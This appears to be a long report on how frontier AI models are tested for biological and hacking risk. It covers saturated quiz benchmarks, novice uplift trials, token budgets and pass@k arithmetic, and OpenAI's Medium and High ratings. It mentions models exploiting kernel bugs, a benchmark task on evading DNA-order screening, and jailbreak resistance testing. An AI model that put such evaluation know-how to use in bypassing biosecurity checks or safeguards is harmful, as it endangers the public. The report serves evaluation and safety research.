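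Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had exploited another use-after-free bug in the kernel's networking code to take full control of some servers. Ubuntu and Red Hat did not yet have fixes. Ten days after OpenAI's October run, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws, with 43 more in preparation and 299 under public discussion.

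Models can also write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every known attack route without changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked some routes and left others open. Heelan had made the same mistake with the Kerberos bug, and o3 had caught it in some runs.

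## Older biology and hacking tests that stopped separating models

Evaluators can now test hacking on real software such as Firefox or the Linux kernel, because a computer can quickly confirm that an attack works. Biology has no equally quick check, so developers have relied heavily on written questions. By early 2025, models scored so high on several sets of these questions that the results had become hard to interpret. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are too high for it to tell models apart or rule out a risk.

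Saturation undermines safety claims because a written test is better evidence of safety than of danger. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own questions on hazardous knowledge. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps.

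Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that any dangerous model would score above 80% on a test. If half of all harmless models score above 80% too, a high score raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 18%. If 95% of harmless models score that high, a high score raises the chance only to about 10.5%. A score below 80% would still be reassuring, but few new models score that low.

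A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. The released version of GPT-4.5 scored 0% on all five stages of OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the pre-mitigation version scored 59% on one stage.

### Tests that chat models had already caught up with

WMDP, the public quiz on hazardous knowledge that OpenAI used to test deep research, gives four options for each question. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two open models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable substitute.

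GPT-4, a chat model, scored 82% on the biology questions in March 2024, six months before the release of o1-preview. In February 2025, every OpenAI model from o1 to deep research, including GPT-4.5, scored between 83% and 90%. Scores were already so high that neither reasoning training nor a much larger model could raise them much.

WMDP is still useful for one of its original purposes, checking whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues used a method called unlearning to cut one open model's biology score from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 73% to 69%. But in a separate experiment on hacking knowledge, further training restored the lost performance.

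Models have more room to improve on the chemistry questions. GPT-4 scored 60% on them in 2024, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 59% to 78% for open models, including Beam, the company's first. Reflection AI took the answer letter to which each model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first, so these scores may understate what reasoning models can do.

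SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the source of the virology questions that OpenAI and Anthropic used, is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, virologists averaged 22.1% even with internet access and questions from their own specialities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already outscored them. On OpenAI's easier version, which has one correct answer per question, GPT-4o matched the average human.

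Reasoning models then pulled well ahead. Götting and colleagues published the VCT in April 2025, and the leading reasoning model in their study beat 94% of the virologists, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Several of Zhang's co-authors work at SecureBio.

The VCT's all-or-nothing marking may make the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get a question with six statements right about 23% of the time, if the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, that rises to about 53%, so a fairly small advantage on each statement more than doubles the score. The marking also keeps expert scores well below the maximum, so models could pass the human baseline long before they saturated the test.

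### Tests that fell to reasoning models

On other tests, chat models still scored well below the human baseline or the maximum when reasoning models arrived. The table compares one model of each kind on five tests, using the single-answer version of the virology questions.

| Test | Human baseline | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | – | GPT-4, 82% | o1, 86% |
| Virology questions | 40% | GPT-4o, 41% | o1, 59% |
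| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | GPT-4o, 57% | o1-preview, 81% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38% | GPT-4.5, 29% | o3-mini, above 38% |
| OpenAI's high-school hacking challenges | – | GPT-4.5, 53% | o3, 89% |

These pairs show which tests still had room for higher scores in late 2024, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning training because the models also differ in other ways.

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions that FutureHouse wrote to measure whether models can do research tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures and planning experiments. A test like this can stop being useful for ruling out a risk while models still miss many of its questions. Anthropic said in February 2025 that the four parts it used were saturated, but in Zhang's study, models from mid-2025 working alone scored about 60% on LAB-Bench.

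BioLP-Bench has 800 questions based on 11 laboratory protocols. In early 2025, o3-mini and deep research passed its expert average, but this is a weak standard because the experts were graduate students, while PhD-level scientists set the baseline for ProtocolQA. The two tests are supposed to measure similar skills, but two models with similar ProtocolQA scores can differ by a factor of two on BioLP-Bench.

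OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA covers the same laboratory mistakes as the multiple-choice version, but it was still difficult more than a year after the multiple-choice version had looked too easy. GPT-5.3 Codex, a 2026 model, scored 43.8%, below the 54% that scientists scored when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

Public hacking tests kept separating models for longer. o3 left little room for improvement on OpenAI's high-school challenges, but plenty remained on the professional ones and on Cybench, where o1 had solved fewer than half of the challenges. The bigger problems with these tests were that many solutions were online and that success did not carry over to OpenAI's simulated networks.

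### Harder questions and longer tasks

Developers and outside testers have mainly replaced the older tests with harder questions kept off the internet and longer tasks that models complete with tools. SecureBio produced several of the new question sets. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens of particular concern, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology requires rare specialist knowledge and has no answer options. In November 2026, Reflection AI ran these tests and the text-only questions from an updated VCT on 13 open models, including its own.

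| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21% | GLM-5.2, 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | Beam, 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 48% |

The best closed models probably score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 68% on World-Class Biology in June. The expert scores are also a rough comparison, because most experts answered only questions matched to their fields, while the models answered every question.

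Some of these newer tests are already becoming less useful for comparing models. On the pathogen test, all 13 models beat the expert reference score, and the best five were within one percentage point of each other, or about one question out of 100. That gap is too small to separate today's leading open models, though a much better model could still stand out because there are nearly 40 points left to gain.

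Progress on agentic tasks has been just as uneven. Reflection AI gave the 13 open models ABC-Bench's task of designing DNA fragments. Three succeeded on every completed attempt, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once. On the task of evading the checks on DNA orders, the best average score was only 46%. Each task has just ten problems, so small differences between models mean little.

By the time it released Claude 3.7, Anthropic had arranged its hacking tests in order of difficulty. It scored each challenge from 0 to 10, based partly on how long the work takes people. It would run the hardest challenges only if a model did well enough on the medium ones, or if experts judged that the model had become much more useful to unskilled attackers. This saves effort and keeps harder challenges available for when the easy ones stop being informative.

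Capture-the-flag challenges can still separate models if they are hard enough, as the wide spread of scores in CAISI's April 2026 test showed. For longer attacks, evaluators use cyber ranges. An agent can fail at any step of a long attack, such as UK AISI's 32-step one, so a range takes longer to saturate than a set of separate puzzles. Ranges also cost more to build, and evaluators have fewer of them to average over.

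### Novices on paper

None of these tests shows whether a model would help a person who lacks the skills to do the work alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this with written and computer-based tasks, including several of the tests above. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

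On the VCT, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. The molecular biology test was the only one where experts still outscored novices using models, 33% to 25%.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across the study, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without a model. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The improvement is still large, but the quiz results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did the coding and agentic tasks.

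Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. Some of the novices' benefit may therefore have come from copying good answers, which would be much less useful in a laboratory, where someone has to carry out the instructions. On one long virology task, the models gave no benefit, perhaps because both groups had received the key research paper.

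### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much more realistic trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

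Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main result depended on the middle three, which together resemble the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

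Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help people grow cells. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That is stronger evidence, but excluding people who dropped out makes the comparison less reliable. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

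Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but cannot show whether there was a modest one.

The trial was less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had intended because the work proved difficult. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

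The transcripts suggest why strong scores on written tests did not lead to more success. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, mistakes a novice has little chance of spotting. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph, though people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

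A smaller 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues had a similar result. Ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with a model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Both trials are limited as evidence about later models. Hong's participants used models from 2025, and half of the participants came from biological fields. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain, though that person might also have more time and determination. Neither trial tested people with some laboratory training, who could probably make better use of a model.

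Reflection AI's small 2026 trial of Beam didn't separate the models because the task was too hard, the opposite problem from saturation. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group had a higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one participant earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The scores fit that conclusion, but the trial couldn't measure uplift because no group worked with the internet alone. It also tested only written plans, though Reflection AI has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models.

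### Epoch AI's critique and the case for precaution

Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public question sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT, and Epoch AI considered all but the VCT largely saturated.

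Epoch AI's main criticism was that nobody knows how well these tests predict real danger. WMDP resembles a science quiz. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors deliberately added to published procedures, but someone planning an attack could look up the correct procedure. Epoch AI thought the VCT was more informative because it covers practical knowledge that people in the field rarely write down. It still doubted that success on multiple-choice questions meant that a model could help an amateur.

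The unpublished tests were even harder to assess. Developers have a good reason to keep dangerous details secret, but they also left out information that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores on Anthropic's planning trial. Readers had to trust the companies, which have an incentive to test too little. Epoch AI could find no published biological risk tests from four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

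Epoch AI also thought the tests did not answer the strongest sceptical arguments. One is that making a weapon requires physical skill that people learn only through practice. Another is that it requires an expensive laboratory that is difficult to set up unnoticed. Epoch AI found neither argument decisive, noting that virologists do not treat hands-on skill as clearly more important than other obstacles and that many people already have access to laboratories.

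Despite these criticisms, Epoch AI largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. The tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could help an amateur make a weapon, but they were no longer good evidence that it couldn't. Waiting for proof of danger would be a poor rule when the possible harm is a pandemic and the precautions are filters and stronger security.

Evidence like Hong's trial could justify relaxing the protections later. Its upper estimate of the uplift from mid-2025 models on the three central tasks was 2.35 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable. But Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since. Because a trial like this takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, developers will usually have replaced the tested models by the time the results are ready.

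If developers keep using tests that every new model passes, they will never be able to rule out the risk, and precautionary safeguards will stay in place regardless of what a model can do. Harder tests help because a model can still fail them.

Reflection AI instead asks whether a new model adds to the danger from comparable open models that people can already download, and it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" on that basis. This standard is easy to meet when tests are saturated, because models that may differ in practice get similar scores. It also allows a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to add up to a large increase in risk. OpenAI had worried about this kind of gradual build-up when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

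## Choosing thinking budgets and numbers of attempts for a test

A reasoning model may fail a hard test because it can't do the task, or because the evaluator stopped it too soon or let it try only once. Failure is therefore reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to succeed, and scores depend on the thinking budget and number of attempts as well as on the model.

UK AISI's hacking tests include six tasks that would each take an expert eight hours or more. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too.

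### What each setting does

A thinking budget firmly limits how much a model thinks, while an effort level only influences it. A larger thinking budget improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on just one of four biology tasks.

The total token budget covers a whole attempt, including everything the model reads and writes between steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 16,000 thinking tokens per model call, but 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. Attempts this long exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the software replaced older text with a summary written by the model. A model needs something like this to use a very large budget. A cap on the number of steps can also end an attempt early, as US AISI's limit of 100 messages may have done to o1.

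Extra attempts help only if they differ. How much they differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At temperatures near zero, the model makes almost the same attempt every time. At high temperatures, the attempts vary more but contain more mistakes. Some developers don't let evaluators change the temperature of their reasoning models.

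The evaluator also has to decide which attempt counts. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are right and 40% give the same wrong answer. Ten answers will include at least one right answer 97% of the time, but a majority vote will usually pick the repeated wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any answer in an attempt was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests, sometimes because a model had found a right answer and then replaced it.

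Tools and scaffolds can matter as much as the budget, as METR found when a better scaffold reversed its first impression of o1. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best choice. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's usual scaffold, but a preliminary estimate with the scaffold from OpenAI's Codex coding product was below an hour.

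Finally, the evaluator chooses between a pre-mitigation model and the released one. Their scores may differ for reasons other than refusals. When OpenAI tested deep research on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, it adjusted the settings and tools by hand only for the pre-mitigation version without browsing. Any lead for that version could partly reflect this extra work.

### Calculating pass@k

To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a challenge succeeds, it is better to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* that contain at least one success. Making exactly *k* attempts gives only a yes or a no for each challenge.

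If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, *n* − *c* failed. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

OpenAI ran each CTF challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 runs from 16, which gives these scores for a single challenge:

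| Successful runs out of 16 | Groups of 12 with no success | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 | 0 |
| 1 | 455 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 1 |

If a model solves a challenge once in 16 tries, a random group of 12 of those tries has a 12 in 16 chance of including the success, so the challenge earns three-quarters of full marks. Pass@12 therefore mostly measures whether a model can solve a challenge at all, rather than how reliably it does so.

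The formula is right on average, because any 12 of 16 independent runs are a fair sample of 12 runs. Treating one success in 16 as a success rate of 6.25%, then calculating the chance of at least one success in 12 tries, gives only 0.54. This method gives results that are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

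OpenAI may not have used this formula. Its system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5 both describe pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. If OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16 runs, every challenge solved at least once would score 1 instead of 0.75 or 0.95. It may instead have run several sets with different settings and kept the best, which would favour models tested with more settings.

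Evaluators need to apply the formula to each challenge separately and then average the results. With browsing, deep research succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts at professional challenges. If every challenge had that success rate, 12 attempts would solve more than 98% of them. The actual figure was 70%, because the model solved some challenges often and others never.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar split for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

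### Why the error bars are too narrow

OpenAI uses the bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for single-attempt scores. It randomly redraws runs from those the model made on each challenge, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. OpenAI doesn't redraw the challenges, and it warns that this can make the intervals too narrow.

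If a model fails all 16 runs, every sample redrawn from them also contains only failures, so the confidence interval has no width and wrongly implies that the success rate is exactly zero. A model with a true success rate of 17% would fail all 16 runs about one time in 20, yet it would have an 89% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 12 new attempts.

The score might also have been different with a different set of challenges. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 40 challenges and never solves the other 20. Redrawing its runs gives 50% every time, but with another 40 challenges of the same kind, the score could have been 15 points higher or lower. More attempts at the same challenges would not reduce this uncertainty.

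METR and UK AISI resample the tasks as well as the runs when they calculate intervals. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that width came from resampling the tasks. Such intervals look less impressive than OpenAI's but give a better idea of how the model would do on new tasks.

### When a user can make many attempts

A high pass@k score indicates a realistic threat if the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. Someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can run each version and throw away the failures. Heelan had no such check for his 100 runs of o3 and had to read the reports himself.

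Brown and colleagues, whose 2024 work METR (2026) quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of answers increased ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, common methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred answers, so they could miss a correct answer even when there was one.

Answers to biology problems are usually slow to test. If one answer in ten correctly explains why an experiment failed, and each takes two weeks to try, finding the right one would take 20 weeks on average. A failed step may also use up scarce materials. For this kind of work, the success rate of a single answer, or of the most common answer, is a better guide than pass@10.

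On a live network, a failed attempt can also make the next one harder by alerting the defenders. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker who could start again twice would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. With only one try, the chance is about 30%, and even that assumes a network as easy as the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends adding defenders who can detect and counter attacks, although this makes a test much more complex and expensive.

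The number of attempts also affects the results of safeguard tests. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks spread over several messages, it counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

### What larger budgets added in hacking

Until late 2025, stopping a hacking test early usually made little difference to the result, because many models soon got stuck. Then UK AISI and the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tried much larger budgets on models released by the end of November 2025. They found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10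 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more than the last. Even so, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

The effect is even larger when the institute expresses results as 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) puts the best models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. Models also seemed to be improving faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

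Low token budgets especially understate models' ability to do long tasks. Across hacking and software tasks, UK AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. No model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

UK AISI still uses the 2.5 million token limit to compare models over time. Without it, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. A tight budget can therefore make a saturated test useful for comparing models again, but a model's failure under that budget is poor evidence that it is safe.

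### Where the curves flatten

METR found less benefit from large budgets on its mostly software-based tasks. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

McFadyen's team, led from UK AISI, compared several subjects using the same basic method. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests outside hacking, with budgets well above the usual ones. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain over results at the top of the usual budget range.

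| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in points | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for older models |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
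| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Yes |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The small gains in software partly reflect how large the usual budgets already were. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. Models had no tools on this test and little way of checking their work. The same may be true of many written biology questions, although McFadyen and colleagues note that a different scaffold or a better grader might have revealed a gain.

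They also analysed 71 CTF challenges, on which all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. They count a model as "still improving" if its gain from the last doubling of the budget is equivalent to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With five attempts at each challenge, two extra successes in the last doubling would be enough, so "still improving" doesn't always mean that a larger budget would add much.

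A curve can also flatten either because the model is stuck or because it has little of the task left to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the 32-step attack, probably because it could get no further. A later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the end, and it finished 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Other evidence suggests that curves for a single model eventually flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a plateau for models from every release period it studied. But joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (June 2026), points out that gains from one long attempt can level off while many shorter attempts keep adding successes.

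McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that split the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of problems solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt. Evaluators therefore need to try both approaches before concluding that more computing no longer helps.

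METR and McFadyen's team draw these curves by letting a model work under a large budget and recording when it succeeds. A model that knows it has only a small budget might plan its work differently, so reading low-budget scores off a long run may underestimate what the model can do with a small budget. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

### Scores at different effort levels

Some developers now publish scores at several effort levels, and the effect of effort can differ greatly between models. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on the Diamond part of FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% whatever its effort level.

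Maximum effort doesn't always give the best results. In a correction to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic noted that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort.

A newer model may also do better with fewer tokens. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported a success rate of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used substantially fewer output tokens, so comparing the success rates alone understates the improvement.

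### A procedure for choosing settings

These results suggest a way to choose settings for a dangerous capability test:

1. Start from the threat. Decide who might misuse the model, what they could spend, and whether they could check each attempt. Give the model the tools they would have. Use a pre-mitigation version if they could get past refusals, and tell the model whether its answers are right only if they could find out too.
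2. Tune the scaffold, effort level and temperature on practice tasks, then run the real test on separate ones. METR works this way and makes six attempts at each task. When comparing models, put similar effort into tuning each one.
3. Keep doubling the token budget until scores level off, and try both long attempts and several shorter ones. Check how the remaining failures ended. If many ran out of tokens, the budget is still too small. If a larger budget is unaffordable, describe the score as a lower bound.
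4. Publish the whole curve, with the number of attempts, the success rate of a single attempt and the cost. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate gives the average cost of a success, so $10 attempts that work 5% of the time cost $200 per success.
5. Estimate what someone with more money, or the same money later, could add. If the last doubling raised the score from 40% to 46%, ten times the budget might raise it to about 66%, as long as the trend continues. Falling prices could put that budget within reach of many more people.

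Irregular and UK AISI suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. Below it, attempts often end before they can succeed, and above it, evaluators spend more on attempts that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible estimate of what a cost-conscious criminal would spend. But an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may spend far more, so testing at that budget can't show the limit of what a model can do.

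The single-attempt rate matters because other ways of counting successes can hide how reliable a model is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of hacking tests and says the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in another set at least once. The second figure includes challenges that the model may have failed on most attempts.

### Do maximum settings overstate ordinary risk?

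One objection to testing at maximum settings is that few people will use tens of millions of tokens on each of many attempts. Such tests could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, and lead developers to add restrictions that inconvenience everyone else.

The objection is strongest when a test gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. Telling a model whether its answers were right nearly tripled the benefit of resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam, from 9 points to 25. Such feedback is realistic for an exploit but not for most laboratory advice. Choosing the best result after the fact can exaggerate a model's capability even more. METR once calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. It came to about 10 hours, nearly four times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but METR doubted that anyone could build such an agent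 if it had only one attempt per task.

METR also treats its scores as rough upper limits on real-world ability, because agents usually do worse in messy real settings than in tests, and a larger budget may not close that gap.

In hacking, though, attackers could afford the large budgets. UK AISI's most expensive attempts cost less than $60, and an attacker can make more without special permission. A developer trying to rule out a danger also has to consider what a determined user could do, because the people most likely to cause serious harm are not ordinary users. Scores at low budgets are still useful because they show how many people could get the same help cheaply. A model that can find a working attack for $10 poses a different problem from one that takes $10,000, even if both succeed at maximum settings.

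## What the "medium" risk rating meant and how long it held

Turning test scores into a single risk rating takes judgement, because the scores depend so much on budgets and the number of attempts. In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, a month after rating GPT-4o Low. It soon gave a chat model a Medium rating too, which weakened the apparent link between reasoning training and more dangerous models. By April 2025 OpenAI had stopped using the Medium rating.

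### What Medium and High meant

OpenAI's 2023 framework defined each level by what a model could do or help someone do, not by a test score.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN threats | Gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat |
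| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed | With tools, develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack when given a detailed strategy |
| Persuasion | Is about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
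| Model autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase | Does new, open-ended machine learning work on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

In biology, a Medium rating mainly meant that a model could help experts reproduce a known threat, and a High rating that it could help novices create one. OpenAI considered the risk from helping experts limited because they already have the knowledge, and a reputation to protect. Helping people with basic training would greatly increase the number who could make a weapon.

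OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower after safeguards. A model rated High without safeguards could still qualify if safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted users, brought it down to Medium. For the o1 models, OpenAI kept the ratings the same before and after safeguards, "to err on the side of caution". If it had done the same with a High model, its rule would have blocked the release.

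A Medium rating did not oblige OpenAI to add any particular protection, but the company strengthened some anyway. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes new refusal policies for CBRN requests, filtering of sensitive training data and closer monitoring, all focused on the categories that had reached Medium.

The tests did not match the definitions well. Among the Medium and High levels, only Medium in cybersecurity included a number. It measured time saved, but OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating largely on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges that the model attempted alone. The framework included sample tests that were closer to the definitions. In one, security professionals would look for bugs with and without a GPT model. In another, biologists with PhDs would write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a model. OpenAI labelled these tests as illustrations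 and left the pass marks as "X%".

When a result reached or approached one of OpenAI's thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group looked at the evidence more closely and decided on a level, so no score produced a rating automatically. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which its board could overrule. When the framework came out, Mowshowitz welcomed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but called it very vague in places. He also thought the High threshold for autonomy was too high, and warned that the system relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit instead of gaming the metrics.

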